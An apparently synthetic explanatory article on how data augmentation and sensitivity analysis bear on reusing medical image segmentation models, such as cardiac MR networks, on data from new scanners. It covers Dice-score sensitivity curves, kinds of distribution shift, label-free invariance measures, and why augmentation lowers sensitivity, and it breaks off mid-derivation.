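# Data augmentation, model sensitivity, and when a model can be deployed without retraining

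## Augmentation, sensitivity and the question of reuse

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its data, such as rotated, mirrored or brightened photographs. In sensitivity analysis, an analyst alters the inputs of a trained model step by step and records how much its output or accuracy changes. Both are relevant to the common problem of deciding whether a trained model needs retraining before it is used on data from a different source.

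Suppose a hospital wants software to outline the chambers of the heart in magnetic resonance (MR) images. Doctors use the outlines to calculate how much blood the heart holds and pumps, and a trained expert needs about 20 minutes to draw them for one patient at two points of the heartbeat. A suitable neural network has already been published. Bai, Sinclair and colleagues (2018), in *Automated cardiovascular magnetic resonance image analysis with fully convolutional networks*, trained it on scans of 3,975 volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested it on 600 others. The task is segmentation: the network assigns every pixel to a class, such as "left ventricle" or "background", and the pixels of one class form a mask. The usual measure of success is the Dice score, which compares the network's mask A with an expert's mask B:

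Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no overlap. On the 600 test subjects, the network averaged 0.94 for the cavity of the left ventricle, 0.88 for its muscular wall and 0.90 for the right ventricle. Two human experts agree with each other about as closely.

The hospital's scanner, however, is a different machine. All the training scans came from one scanner model under one imaging protocol, and most of the volunteers were healthy people in middle or later life. Bai and colleagues warned that the network might not generalise well to other vendors' scans. They showed four example cases from two outside collections, and the network did well on two and failed on two. *Improving the Generalizability of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Segmentation on CMR Images* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2020) later tested the same method on far more patients. On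 100 patients from a French hospital, the three scores fell to 0.81, 0.70 and 0.68. The standard deviation for the right ventricle was 0.31, against 0.05 on the UK Biobank, so the network probably segmented many of the French hearts well and others very badly. Chen and colleagues also trained a second network on the same British volunteers, with a larger architecture and different image preparation and augmentation. It scored 0.90, 0.81 and 0.82 on the French scans.

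The hospital can use the published network as it is, prepare its own scans so that they resemble the training scans, adapt a small part of the network, or retrain it. Computing is a small part of the work of retraining. Bai and colleagues repaired their failures with about two hours of further training, but for one of the outside collections they needed expert outlines of 80 subjects, or roughly 27 hours of drawing at 20 minutes each. Using the network unchanged avoids this work, but the network may fail without anyone noticing. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that images in clinical use come without correct answers, so performance is difficult or impossible to assess.

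### Transformations, augmentation and sensitivity analysis

A transformation is a defined change to an input, with a parameter that sets its strength. For example, a heart scan can be rotated by θ degrees, where θ is the parameter and θ = 0 leaves the scan unchanged. Let T(x, θ) be the transformed version of an input x, and let f(x) be the model's output for x.

Data augmentation adds such transformed copies to the training data, with the label kept or transformed to match. Castro and colleagues describe it as applying random, controlled perturbations to produce additional plausible data points. Bai and colleagues randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled their heart scans and varied the intensity, drawing new values for every batch of 20 images. The augmentation range is the set of values that the transformation parameters can take during training. Chen and colleagues drew rotation angles between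 −30 and +30 degrees and scale factors between 0.7 and 1.4, and also mirrored images at random.

Whether the label stays or moves depends on what the model has to deliver. Invariance means that the output stays the same when the input is transformed:

f(T(x, θ)) = f(x)

A photograph of a skin lesion still shows the same lesion after slight brightening, and a classifier should return the same diagnosis. Equivariance means that the output changes in step with the input:

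f(T(x, θ)) = T(f(x), θ)

The same transformation can call for either invariance or equivariance, depending on the task. Rotating an image should not change the diagnosis of a skin lesion (invariance), but it should rotate the outline of a tumour (equivariance). Mirroring a brain scan should also mirror the tumour's outline, whereas brightening the scan should leave the outline unchanged. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, apply the same small filters at every position, which makes them equivariant to shifts but not to rotation, mirroring or scaling. Chen and colleagues note that current methods still rely heavily on augmentation for those transformations.

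In *Sensitivity analysis for interpretation of machine learning based segmentation models* (2021), Ankenbrand, Shainberg and colleagues define sensitivity analysis as exploring how input transformations affect a model's predictions. An analyst could take one heart scan with an expert's mask, rotate both in steps of five degrees, run the network on each rotated scan and compute the Dice score. The plot of score against angle is a sensitivity curve. If the hospital requires a Dice score of 0.85 and the curve stays above that from −20 to +15 degrees, those angles are the tolerated range. The analyst has to be able to run the model but doesn't need its training data or access to its internals.

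A requirement of this kind concerns performance, not stability. For example, if a network labels every pixel "background", its output is perfectly stable under rotation but useless.

The phrase "sensitivity analysis" has had several meanings. Ankenbrand and colleagues trace it to the electrical engineer Bernard Widrow, who studied the errors that arise when a network's weights, its internal numerical settings, are disturbed. Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990), in *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, derived an approximation for the probability of an output error as a function of the percentage change in the weights. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, cover disturbances of both inputs and weights. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) uses the phrase for how strongly each input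 feature influences the output, which helps in deciding which features to collect or drop. The "robustness curves" of Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, are closest to the sensitivity curve. Levene and Harris perturb a network's inputs, treat the network as a black box and estimate a probable upper limit on its error.

In diagnostic testing, "sensitivity" means the share of people with a disease whom the test correctly flags, which is unrelated to the sensitivity discussed here. A tumour detector can have high diagnostic sensitivity and low sensitivity to rotation, and a hospital would want both.

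### Three kinds of distribution shift

A new source is any origin of data, such as a hospital, scanner, camera or population, that did not supply the training data. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model receives in use. If X is the input and Y is the label, distribution shift is a change in the joint distribution P(X, Y), and its effects depend on which part of that distribution changed.

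**Changed inputs.** The distribution of images, P(X), changes, but the right answer for any given image, P(Y | X), stays the same. This is called covariate shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives different scanners and acquisition protocols as a common cause in medicine. Differences between patients can also cause it. Castro and colleagues imagine a brain-tumour model trained on mostly older patients in a 3-tesla research scanner, then used on patients of other ages in clinics with 1.5-tesla scanners. They call the difference in image quality "acquisition shift" and the age-related difference in brain size and appearance "population shift".

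In a **prevalence shift**, some classes become more or less common, but each class looks as it did before: P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of chest X-rays from patients with pneumonia and on 10% of those from patients without it. In a clinic where 30% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the shadow a 77% chance of having the disease. In a clinic where 5% have it, the chance is 30%. A classifier that learned its probabilities in the first clinic will greatly overestimate the chance of pneumonia for such patients in the second. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) holds that models need recalibration after such a shift and that a tuned decision threshold may no longer be the right one.

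Papers define prevalence shift differently. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, define it as a change in P(Y) with P(Y | X) preserved. Castro and colleagues and *Shift Happens* (2021) instead hold P(X | Y) constant. The X-ray example shows why P(Y | X) cannot be preserved under prevalence shift when the appearance of each class is fixed.

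**The relation between input and label may change.** The same image might receive a different label, or the same disease might look different in the body. Two hospitals may use different grading scales, or follow different rules about where a structure ends. In Chen and colleagues' heart data, three groups of observers had labelled the three collections under independent protocols, and the outlines of the right ventricle and the heart muscle varied significantly near the base of the heart. Part of a network's apparent error on a new source may therefore be a disagreement between experts. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution for changed labelling without explicit assumptions about how it changed, and suggest that part of the data may have to be relabelled.

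Transformations can imitate only changes in a model's inputs, and only some of those. Rotation, coarser resolution, lower contrast and added noise can reasonably stand in for a different scanner or protocol. Differences between patients are harder to imitate. Rescaling an image enlarges the heart but does not thicken its wall relative to the chamber. Chen and colleagues' better network underestimated the heart muscle of some patients, including some with abnormally thick walls. Ankenbrand and colleagues say that their software will not help evaluate subtle differences beyond simple transformations, such as those linked to race or gender, without a model that can artificially introduce them into an image. *RadEdit* (2023) takes this approach, using a generative model to edit medical images and stress-test other models.

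Class frequencies are a property of the whole dataset, so altering images one at a time cannot reproduce a change in them. To simulate prevalence shift, Roschewitz and colleagues resampled their test sets to contain different proportions of each class. Castro and colleagues make a similar point about training, that augmentations which leave the label unchanged teach a model more about how each class can look but nothing about how common it is. Augmentation also cannot reproduce a change in the relation between images and labels, because each transformation either keeps the old label or moves it with the image, which assumes that the old labelling rule still holds. A sensitivity curve therefore cannot show that the new hospital draws the border of the ventricle in a different place.

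Real data sources mix these shifts, and correcting for the wrong one can do harm. Roschewitz and colleagues note that recalibrating a model's outputs often corrects for a prevalence shift but may drastically degrade calibration if the images have changed instead. Harmonising the images helps when the scanner is new, but not when the disease has become rarer.

### The expected relation and the argument for reuse

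Augmentation and sensitivity analysis use the same transformations, and Ankenbrand and colleagues expected the amount and type of augmentation to directly affect a model's sensitivity to the corresponding transformations. For example, the performance of a network trained on rotated hearts should vary less under rotation. Their two case studies, one reusing the network of Bai and colleagues and one on a newly trained heart model, did not test this, because they did not compare versions of a model that differed in augmentation. *Investigation of biases in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation* has since reported that different rotational augmentations can strongly affect how performance varies with orientation.

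Training data can have a similar influence without any augmentation. In *Cardiac function assessment with deep-learning-based automatic segmentation*, a network trained on heart volumes rotated to a standard view was sensitive to rotation when given volumes in the original scan orientation. A version trained in that original orientation reached Dice scores of 0.94 for the left ventricle's blood pool, 0.85 for its muscle and 0.91 for the right ventricle's blood pool, close to the first network's scores on the rotated volumes. The mismatch could therefore be handled either by rotating the volumes or by retraining the network.

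The practical advice of Ankenbrand and colleagues rests on the expected relation. For their newly trained model, which tolerated only small changes, they recommended use as it was on local scans with an identical protocol and no artefacts, and retraining with more augmentation before use on external data. Behind advice of this sort lies an argument that a sufficiently tolerant model can go to a new source without retraining. Set out in full, it has four premises:

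1. The model's performance stays acceptable over a stated range of transformations. For the hospital this might mean a Dice score of at least 0.85 for rotations up to 20 degrees and for moderate changes of contrast, including both at once, since a new scan may be tilted and dark.
2. The new source differs from the old one mainly by those transformations, and within that range. The hospital's scans are tilted by less than 20 degrees, and contrast is the main other respect in which they depart from the UK Biobank's.
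3. The tolerance measured on the available images also holds on the new source's images. A curve drawn from a few healthy British volunteers has to describe the hospital's own patients.
4. No remaining difference pushes performance below the requirement. Whatever else separates the two sources, such as rarer diseases or other labelling habits, has to be harmless enough.

If all four premises are true, the network meets the hospital's requirement on the new scanner and does not need retraining. Augmentation is relevant to premise 1, as a way to widen the range. The following sections test the premises.

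## How to measure a model's sensitivity to a transformation

The argument for reuse starts from a measured range: the transformations under which a model's performance stays acceptable. To find that range for a segmentation model, an analyst needs the model, at least one image and an expert's mask for it. Ankenbrand and colleagues built the procedure into a free Python library called misas, short for "model interpretation through sensitivity analysis for segmentation". The steps are the same with or without the library:

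1. Choose a transformation and a range of parameter values. The range should include the neutral value, which leaves the image unchanged, and should extend beyond what the new source is likely to produce, so that the curve shows where the model fails.
2. Transform the image at each value. Rotation from −180 to +180 degrees in steps of five gives 73 images.
3. If the transformation changes the geometry, as rotation, zooming and cropping do, transform the expert's mask in the same way. Changes of brightness and contrast leave the mask as it is.
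4. Run the model on every transformed image.
5. Score each predicted mask against the matching expert mask, one class at a time.
6. Plot the scores against the parameter.

The analyst needs no training data because only step 4 involves the model. A user of misas wraps the model in a short piece of code that takes an image and returns a mask. Without an expert's mask, the analyst cannot compute a performance score, but can still lay the predicted outlines over the transformed images and look for gross failures.

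Suppose the expert's mask covers 100 pixels, the predicted mask covers 120, and 88 pixels belong to both. The Dice score is 2 × 88 / (100 + 120) = 0.80. The model missed 12 pixels of the structure and wrongly added 32.

Repeating this at several angles might give the following curve. The values are illustrative and the same in both directions.

| Rotation (degrees) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
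| Dice score | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

If the hospital allows a loss of 0.05 from the score on the unrotated image, the floor is 0.85 and the tolerated range is 20 degrees either way. The curve crosses the floor between 20 and 30 degrees, and testing in smaller steps would show where. This rule makes sense only if the starting score is good enough. A model that starts at 0.60 and never falls below 0.58 has a wide tolerated range, but the hospital should still reject it.

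The measured sensitivity also depends on whether the analyst transforms the scan before or after it is prepared for the network. Many pipelines standardise a scan's brightness during preparation. If the analyst darkens the raw scan, this step may undo most of the change, but if the analyst darkens the prepared image, the network receives the full change. The example code for misas prepares the image first and then transforms it. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) added artefacts to brain scans before each model's own preparation steps. This order is closer to deployment, because a new scanner alters the scan before any software receives it.

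### Two case studies on heart scans

Ankenbrand and colleagues first applied misas to the previous section's problem of whether the UK Biobank network of Bai and colleagues would work on other scans. They used the Data Science Bowl Cardiac Challenge, a public collection of heart scans from 1,140 patients. It gives the volume of the left ventricle at two points of the heartbeat but no masks, which they wanted as initial training data for another heart model. They documented the work in misas' online *Case Study* notebook on model suitability. On the first scan they tried, the network found parts of the left ventricle and its muscular wall but missed the right ventricle. It did no better on most of ten further scans.

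They then took one scan for which they already had a mask and ran the network on it in all eight orientations (four rotations, each with and without mirroring). The prediction looked perfect when the scan was turned 90 degrees clockwise. The failure came from the file format, not the scanner or the patients. The network normally reads NIfTI images, but the challenge scans were in DICOM, which stores the image axes differently.

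Image size also mattered, because the filters of a convolutional network respond to features of a certain size in pixels. The challenge images range from 120 to 736 pixels. The Dice score was stable between about 120 and 320 pixels and fell to zero below 100 and above 500. Other transformations had less effect. The network tolerated rotations from −80 to +40 degrees and a wide range of brightness and contrast, and it worked with little of the surrounding anatomy as long as the whole left ventricle remained in the picture. Ankenbrand and colleagues concluded that a user should rotate the challenge scans by 90 degrees, scale them to 256 pixels and run the network unchanged.

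This is good evidence that the network's first failures were easy to fix. It is much weaker evidence about accuracy on the whole collection, because every curve came from a single scan. The sample scans also have inconsistent orientations, according to the notebook, so one fixed rotation may leave some of them wrongly oriented. Ankenbrand and colleagues had no masks for the collection, so they could not score the prepared scans directly, but they could have used the supplied heart volumes for an indirect check.

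The range for rotation may be lopsided because the analyst measures the angle from the heart's position in the chosen scan, which may differ from the typical position in the training data. If this heart lay 20 degrees from the typical position, the network would tolerate 60 degrees either way from the typical position. Another patient's scan would then give a shifted range, which affects how to read any such curve.

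The second case study used a model that Ankenbrand and colleagues had trained themselves. It outlines the heart in cross-sections of the chest from very strong MRI scanners, to help operators even out the magnetic field. They fine-tuned it on only 90 images from 4 subjects, starting from a network trained on a different view of the heart. On an untransformed validation image, it scored 0.78 for the left ventricle and 0.77 for the heart muscle.

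The model's performance depended heavily on orientation, and its score for the left ventricle was zero in four of the eight orientations. It tended to place the heart on the right of the image, where the heart normally appears in such cross-sections, even after a half turn had moved it to the left. The model had evidently learned to use position as a cue, which is reasonable if every scan is in the standard orientation.

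The model also failed on spike artefacts. An MR scanner records an image as a set of spatial frequencies, known as k-space, and electrical interference can add a spike at one frequency. In the reconstructed image, the spike becomes stripes across the whole picture. The model tolerated only weak spikes very close to the centre of k-space, which produce broad, gradual variations in brightness. With other spikes the segmentation failed, and the predicted heart muscle was sometimes striped too. None of the training images had contained such a pattern.

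Ankenbrand and colleagues describe most of the model's curves as sharp peaks around the neutral value, so they advise retraining it before any use on external data. They add that it needed more training data in any case. The results in the second notebook, misas' *Case Study* on model robustness, are more mixed. Performance stayed stable for rotations from −40 to +80 degrees, and the model handled strong unevenness in the magnetic field, which shades an image gradually from light to dark. The main reasons to retrain are therefore specific weaknesses, especially to spikes and mirroring, and the modest starting scores.

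Both notebooks also contain scores that are misleading on their own. When Ankenbrand and colleagues cropped a scan so tightly that no right ventricle remained, the first network predicted none and received a Dice score of 1.0, because misas counts two empty masks as perfect agreement. In the second study, the background class never scored below 0.96, even in orientations where the model missed the heart completely, so including it in an average would have hidden much of the failure.

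### Measures that need no labels

A hospital usually has many scans without expert masks, but it can still compare the model's output for an image x with its output for the transformed image T(x, θ). For segmentation, the analyst rotates the first predicted mask by the same angle as the image and computes its Dice score against the second predicted mask. For classification, several measures compare different parts of the network.

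None of these comparisons uses the correct answer, so a classifier that always returns "healthy" with the same probability looks perfectly invariant. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the outputs of image classifiers changed as the images were rotated in steps of 45 degrees. Untrained networks with random weights gave far steadier output probabilities than networks trained on rotated digits. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network responds little to any input. A stability score should therefore be reported with an accuracy score, at least on the original data.

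**Change in predicted probabilities.** A classifier ends with a softmax function, which turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, compare the probabilities u for the original image and q for the transformed image by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(u ‖ q) = Σᵢ uᵢ log(uᵢ / qᵢ)

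The sum runs over the classes, and a value of 0 means the probabilities are identical. The divergence suits a classifier because it compares the outputs that a user receives, but it does not show whether the decision changed. Suppose a model gives "tumour" a probability of 0.51 before rotation and 0.49 after it. The diagnosis changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008 (with natural logarithms). A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a divergence of 0.18 without changing the diagnosis.

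Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, saw the same fault in a related divergence and proposed "effective invariance" instead. If the predicted class changes, the score is 0. If it stays the same, the score is the geometric mean of the two confidences:

EI = √(p · pₜ)

Here p is the model's confidence in its predicted class for the original image, and pₜ is its confidence for the transformed image. The flipped diagnosis now scores 0 and the stable one scores 0.89. Across 150 image classifiers, higher scores were associated with higher accuracy, so the measure may help estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. However, a constant predictor can still score highly. For example, a model that always predicts "healthy" with 99% confidence scores 0.99. A model with appropriately low confidence on a hard image gets a low score, even if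 rotation changes neither the prediction nor the confidence.

**Change in logits.** Logits are the raw scores that enter the softmax function. Moskalev and colleagues take half the squared distance between the logits for the original and transformed inputs, ½‖f(x) − f(T(x, θ))‖², where f now stands for the logits. This is a stricter test than comparing probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit changes the logits but not the probabilities. For two classes, the logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but the logit error between them is 100. The error also depends on the scale of the logits. If one network's logits are ten times as large as another's, the same relative change produces an error a hundred times as large, so raw logit errors are a poor basis for ranking models.

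**Agreement of saliency maps.** A saliency map marks the pixels that contributed most to a decision. Moskalev and colleagues compute one map for the original image and one for the rotated image, rotate the second map back, and take the cosine similarity between them. A value of 1 means the network relied on the same parts of the object in the same proportions.

They used these measures to compare two ways of making a small network invariant to quarter turns and cyclic sideways shifts. One network learned from augmented images of handwritten digits. The other had invariance built into its first layer, which applies the same weights to every transformed version of the image and pools the results, so the layer's output cannot change when the image is transformed.

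| Transformation | Source of invariance | Accuracy | Logit error | Saliency agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Built in | 94.6% | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Shift | Built in | 96.6% | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Shift | Augmentation | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |

The accuracies are almost the same, so a sensitivity curve would hardly distinguish the two networks. The other columns show that the augmented network reached its correct answers in a different way. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that it learned separate features for separate orientations. This is not a problem for a user who needs only correct answers at the tested angles, but it means that high accuracy on transformed images does not prove that the decision process is invariant. The experiment used simple images and a small network without convolutions, so the size of the gap may differ in medical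 models.

Low saliency agreement can also come from the saliency method, so an analyst cannot tell from this alone whether the network or the method is responsible. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers with the same accuracy, 98.3%, whose inputs differ only by a constant shift in pixel values. Gradient-based maps were the same for both networks, but every attribution method in the comparison failed in some way. *COSE* (2023) uses changes in the maps under transformation to evaluate saliency methods rather than networks.

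**Layer-wise scores.** Apart from saliency, the measures above deal only with the end of the network. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) criticises accuracy-based tests for ignoring how the inner layers represent a transformed image. For instance, losing information and rearranging it may have the same effect on the output, but later layers can recover only information that was rearranged. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) proposes two scores that distinguish these cases, the Subspace-based Equivariance and Invariance Scores.

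To compute them, an analyst records one layer's activations for a batch of images and for the transformed batch. Each set becomes a table with one row for every position in the layer's spatial grid and one column for every combination of image and channel. After reducing each table to the main directions of variation, which together explain 99% of the variance, the analyst applies canonical correlation analysis. This standard technique finds pairs of weightings, wᵢ for the first table and vᵢ for the second, whose weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. With r pairs and correlations ρᵢ, the scores are:

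S_equiv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ

S_inv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|

The equivariance score is high if a linear rearrangement of one set of activations recovers the other. This condition is looser than equivariance for a segmentation mask, which must rotate by exactly the same angle as the image. The invariance score is high only if the weightings also match, meaning that no rearrangement was needed.

Lin and colleagues tested the invariance and equivariance scores on activations they had transformed themselves. Unchanged activations scored close to 1 on both. Shifted, scaled or rotated activations kept an equivariance score above 0.85 while the invariance score dropped sharply, and random activations scored near zero on both. They then trained an image classifier with and without augmentation by small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Augmentation raised invariance in the deepest layer from about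 0.28 to 0.41, and equivariance in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62. The size of the invariance gain is uncertain because the same type of network reached about 0.34 under standard training elsewhere in the paper. In a segmentation network, augmentation had a similar effect on the layers that compress the image. In the layers that rebuild the mask, it mainly raised equivariance, which is the useful property there.

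Such scores can help a developer find where a network loses spatial information. However, they capture only linear relations between activations, require access to the network's internals, and do not determine how the final output behaves. Kvinge and colleagues point out that a whole network can be invariant even if its feature extractor is not, because the last layers may cancel the difference. In medical models, Mielcarz and colleagues found only partial agreement between the effects on internal representations and on outputs. They added seven kinds of artefact to brain scans and measured how far the representations of five pretrained networks moved. The artefacts that disturbed these representations most were not always the ones that most disturbed the tumour outlines drawn by a separate segmentation model. Some disagreement was to be expected because the two measurements came from different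 networks, but the result does not support replacing a test of the actual task with a test of representations.

The choice of distance can also reverse a comparison. Kvinge and colleagues compared augmented networks with networks that had built-in rotation equivariance. The equivariant networks were more invariant by Euclidean distance between internal features, but the augmented networks were more invariant by a normalised cosine similarity, so a claim that one model is "more invariant" than another means little without the name of the measure.

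### Limits of the method

Ankenbrand and colleagues acknowledge that results for one image do not always apply to others. They advise starting from an image on which the model performs well, because a curve that starts near zero is uninformative. This is sensible, but it selects patients for whom the model already works. They planned a mode for analysing many images at once. The Center for Computational and Theoretical Biology at the University of Würzburg describes misas as stable but still lists reports on multiple inputs as planned work. Until then, an analyst can write a loop that repeats the analysis for each image.

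The number of images needed depends on what you want to measure. Kvinge and colleagues averaged over 50 random images and found that using more made little difference. Detecting rare failures takes a larger sample. If a model fails on 2% of patients, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them.

A mean score can hide failures even when the sample includes them. Suppose nine out of ten scans score 0.93 at a rotation of 20 degrees and the tenth scores 0.20. The mean is 0.86, above the hospital's floor of 0.85, but one patient in ten has a useless outline. The analyst should therefore plot the lowest scores, or the share of patients below the floor, alongside the mean.

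An average over the parameter can also hide low scores. Suppose that 80% of the hospital's scans are straight, 15% are tilted by 10 degrees and 5% by 30 degrees. On the illustrative curve, the expected Dice score is 0.89, but the scans tilted by 30 degrees score only 0.70.

The opposite approach is to search for the worst case. Researchers who study adversarial examples look for the smallest change to an input that alters a model's prediction, however unlikely that change is to occur by accident. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) argue that the distance to such an example is not a valid measure of robustness to natural disturbances. They propose describing the disturbances expected in a given application as a probability distribution and calculating the chance that one of them changes the prediction.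 Their method uses random sampling and suits only inputs with few dimensions, so it can't treat every pixel of a scan separately, but it could work with a distribution over two or three transformation parameters, such as angle and contrast. Like the label-free measures, it has the weakness of ignoring whether the original prediction was right. For a hospital, both the expected case and the worst case within the realistic range matter, but a search over every conceivable change to the pixels would usually be too pessimistic.

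Most sensitivity curves vary one parameter and keep the others neutral. Real scans can be tilted, dark and noisy together, and two changes that are harmless separately may cause a failure in combination. A sensitivity map over two parameters can reveal this, as later work on networks that outline the cerebellum shows. However, the number of predictions grows quickly with each added parameter. With 25 values per parameter, one parameter takes 25 predictions per image, two take 625 and three take 15,625. Testing random combinations takes fewer predictions but may miss a small region of failure.

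A transformation can change an image in ways the analyst did not intend. Rotating an image by 20 degrees slightly blurs it, because the rotated pixels don't line up with the grid and the software has to calculate new values from neighbouring pixels (interpolation). Part of the drop in a rotation curve may therefore reflect sensitivity to blur. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by using only turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which move every pixel of a square image to another exact grid position. These angles are of little use to a hospital whose patients lie a few degrees askew. To check for the effect of interpolation, an analyst can rotate an image by 20 degrees, rotate it back and run the model on the result. If the score has fallen, interpolation caused some of the loss. Interpolation also alters the expert's mask, and thin structures such as the wall of the right ventricle can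 lose or gain a noticeable share of their pixels.

Finally, a curve covers only the transformations that were tested. Ankenbrand and colleagues discovered the failure on spike artefacts because they had included spikes in the test. If they had tested only rotation and uneven shading, the same model would have looked much better. Standard sets of corruptions make a test less dependent on what one analyst thinks to include. According to *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026), medical imaging has been slower to adopt such stress tests than general image classification, where the ImageNet-C benchmark exposed large gaps in robustness. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* adds a benchmark for brain-tumour segmentation that also tests whether a model's stated uncertainty remains reliable as image quality falls. The test protocol in *RobustMedSAM* (2026) covers 35 segmentation datasets from six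 types of imaging and 12 types of corruption. Some corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, apply to every dataset. Others imitate the faults of one imaging technique, such as speckle noise in ultrasound or motion artefacts in MR images.

A standard collection makes results comparable between models, but its strength levels may not match any real scanner. Mielcarz and colleagues chose five settings for each artefact by looking at the images, and they caution against treating the settings as grades of clinical image quality. Their contrast settings lie on both sides of the neutral value, so a higher-numbered setting is not always more severe. Before a hospital can use the range a model tolerates on such a benchmark, it has to measure the noise, blur or ghosting in its own scans and express it in the same parameter.

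## Why augmentation lowers sensitivity

Ankenbrand and colleagues advise retraining their second heart model with more augmentation, which assumes that training on transformed images makes a model's output less sensitive to the same transformations. This has been proved for simple models, and the proofs also show the drawbacks of lowering sensitivity.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the n training images, where the loss ℓ measures how far an output is from its label. With augmentation, the loss for each image becomes an average over the augmentation range:

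R_aug(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_θ[ℓ(f(T(xᵢ, θ)), yᵢ)]

E_θ is the average over random draws of the parameter θ. In segmentation, the same transformation also applies to the mask yᵢ. Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, write the objective in this form. A training program draws one random transformation for each image in a batch, rather than computing the whole average, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the transformed images. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, point out that these adjustments are, on average, the ones that would reduce R_aug.

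With squared loss, the link to sensitivity takes one line of algebra. For a single image x with label y, let f̄(x) be the model's mean output over all the transformed versions. Then

E_θ[(f(T(x, θ)) − y)²] = (f̄(x) − y)² + Var_θ[f(T(x, θ))]

Augmented training minimises the left side. The variance on the right measures sensitivity, because it is zero only if the output is the same for every transformed version. Suppose the label is 1 and a model returns 0.9 for an upright scan and 0.5 for a tilted one. Its average loss is (0.01 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.13, of which 0.09 is the squared error of the mean output and 0.04 is the variance. A model that returns 0.7 for both scans has the same mean output but a loss of 0.09.

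This identity holds for any model, including a deep network, but it does not guarantee that sensitivity falls. A model that always returns 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while one that returns 1.0 and 0.6 is less stable but has a loss of only 0.08. Augmented training therefore leads to the less stable model, which is also the better choice for the hospital.

### Noise as a penalty on the weights

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so f(x) = w·x. Suppose that during training we add independent random noise ε, with mean zero and variance s², to every input value. The average squared loss for one example is

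E[(w·(x + ε) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y) E[w·ε] + E[(w·ε)²]

The middle term is zero because the noise averages to zero. In the last term, the products of different noise values also average to zero, so each weight contributes s² times its own square. This leaves

(w·x − y)² + s²‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Training on noisy copies therefore has the same effect as training on clean data with a penalty on large weights, which statisticians call ridge regression or Tikhonov regularisation. The weights also determine the model's sensitivity. If the input changes by δ, the output changes by w·δ, which can never exceed ‖w‖ times the length of δ.

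Christopher Bishop's *Training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization* (1995) shows that training a nonlinear network with small amounts of input noise penalizes the slope of its output with respect to its input. In *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018), Dao, Gu and colleagues cite Bishop's paper as earlier work on noise and aim to cover more complex transformations, such as crops and rotations.

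A model with a single input shows how augmentation with noise lowers sensitivity and raises the error on clean data. Suppose that x² and xy both average 1 over the training data. The mean squared error of the model wx on clean data is then w² − 2w plus a constant, which is lowest at w = 1. Noise in x with a variance of 0.25 adds 0.25w² to the error, and the sum is lowest at w = 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the input changes by 1, the output now changes by 0.8 instead of 1. The error rises by (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on clean data and falls by 0.05 on data with the same noise as in training, so the retrained model is a better choice than the original for a noisy new source but not for a clean one.

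With a larger noise variance of 1, the slope falls to 0.5 and the error on clean data rises by 0.25. As the variance grows without limit, the slope approaches zero, so the model's output depends less and less on its input.

Noise of this kind makes a linear model less responsive to every change in the input, including changes that carry information about the label. Chen, Dobriban and Lee regard noise as fundamentally different from the transformations they study, because adding noise always changes the distribution of the data. In the example, it raises the average of x² from 1 to 1.25. By contrast, a mirror image of a skin lesion may be as common as the original and have the same diagnosis. A model can become less sensitive to such symmetries without losing accuracy.

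### Transformations that form a group

A set of transformations is a group if it includes the transformation that changes nothing, if applying any two members in succession has the same effect as applying a single member, and if every member can be undone by a member of the set. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, as does the set of all rotations. Rotations between −30 and +30 degrees do not, because two 20-degree rotations make a 40-degree rotation, which is outside the set.

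If training draws transformations uniformly from a whole group, the distribution of augmented data is invariant under that group. Suppose every original image is upright, and training rotates each one by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability. Rotating all the augmented images by another 90 degrees leaves the four versions of each image equally common.

For linear models, the invariance of the data carries over to the best predictor:

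1. Let f be a linear predictor and h a member of the group. Define a second predictor that first applies h to the image and then applies f. It is also linear, because h only rearranges pixels.
2. Both predictors have the same average loss, because applying h leaves the augmented distribution unchanged.
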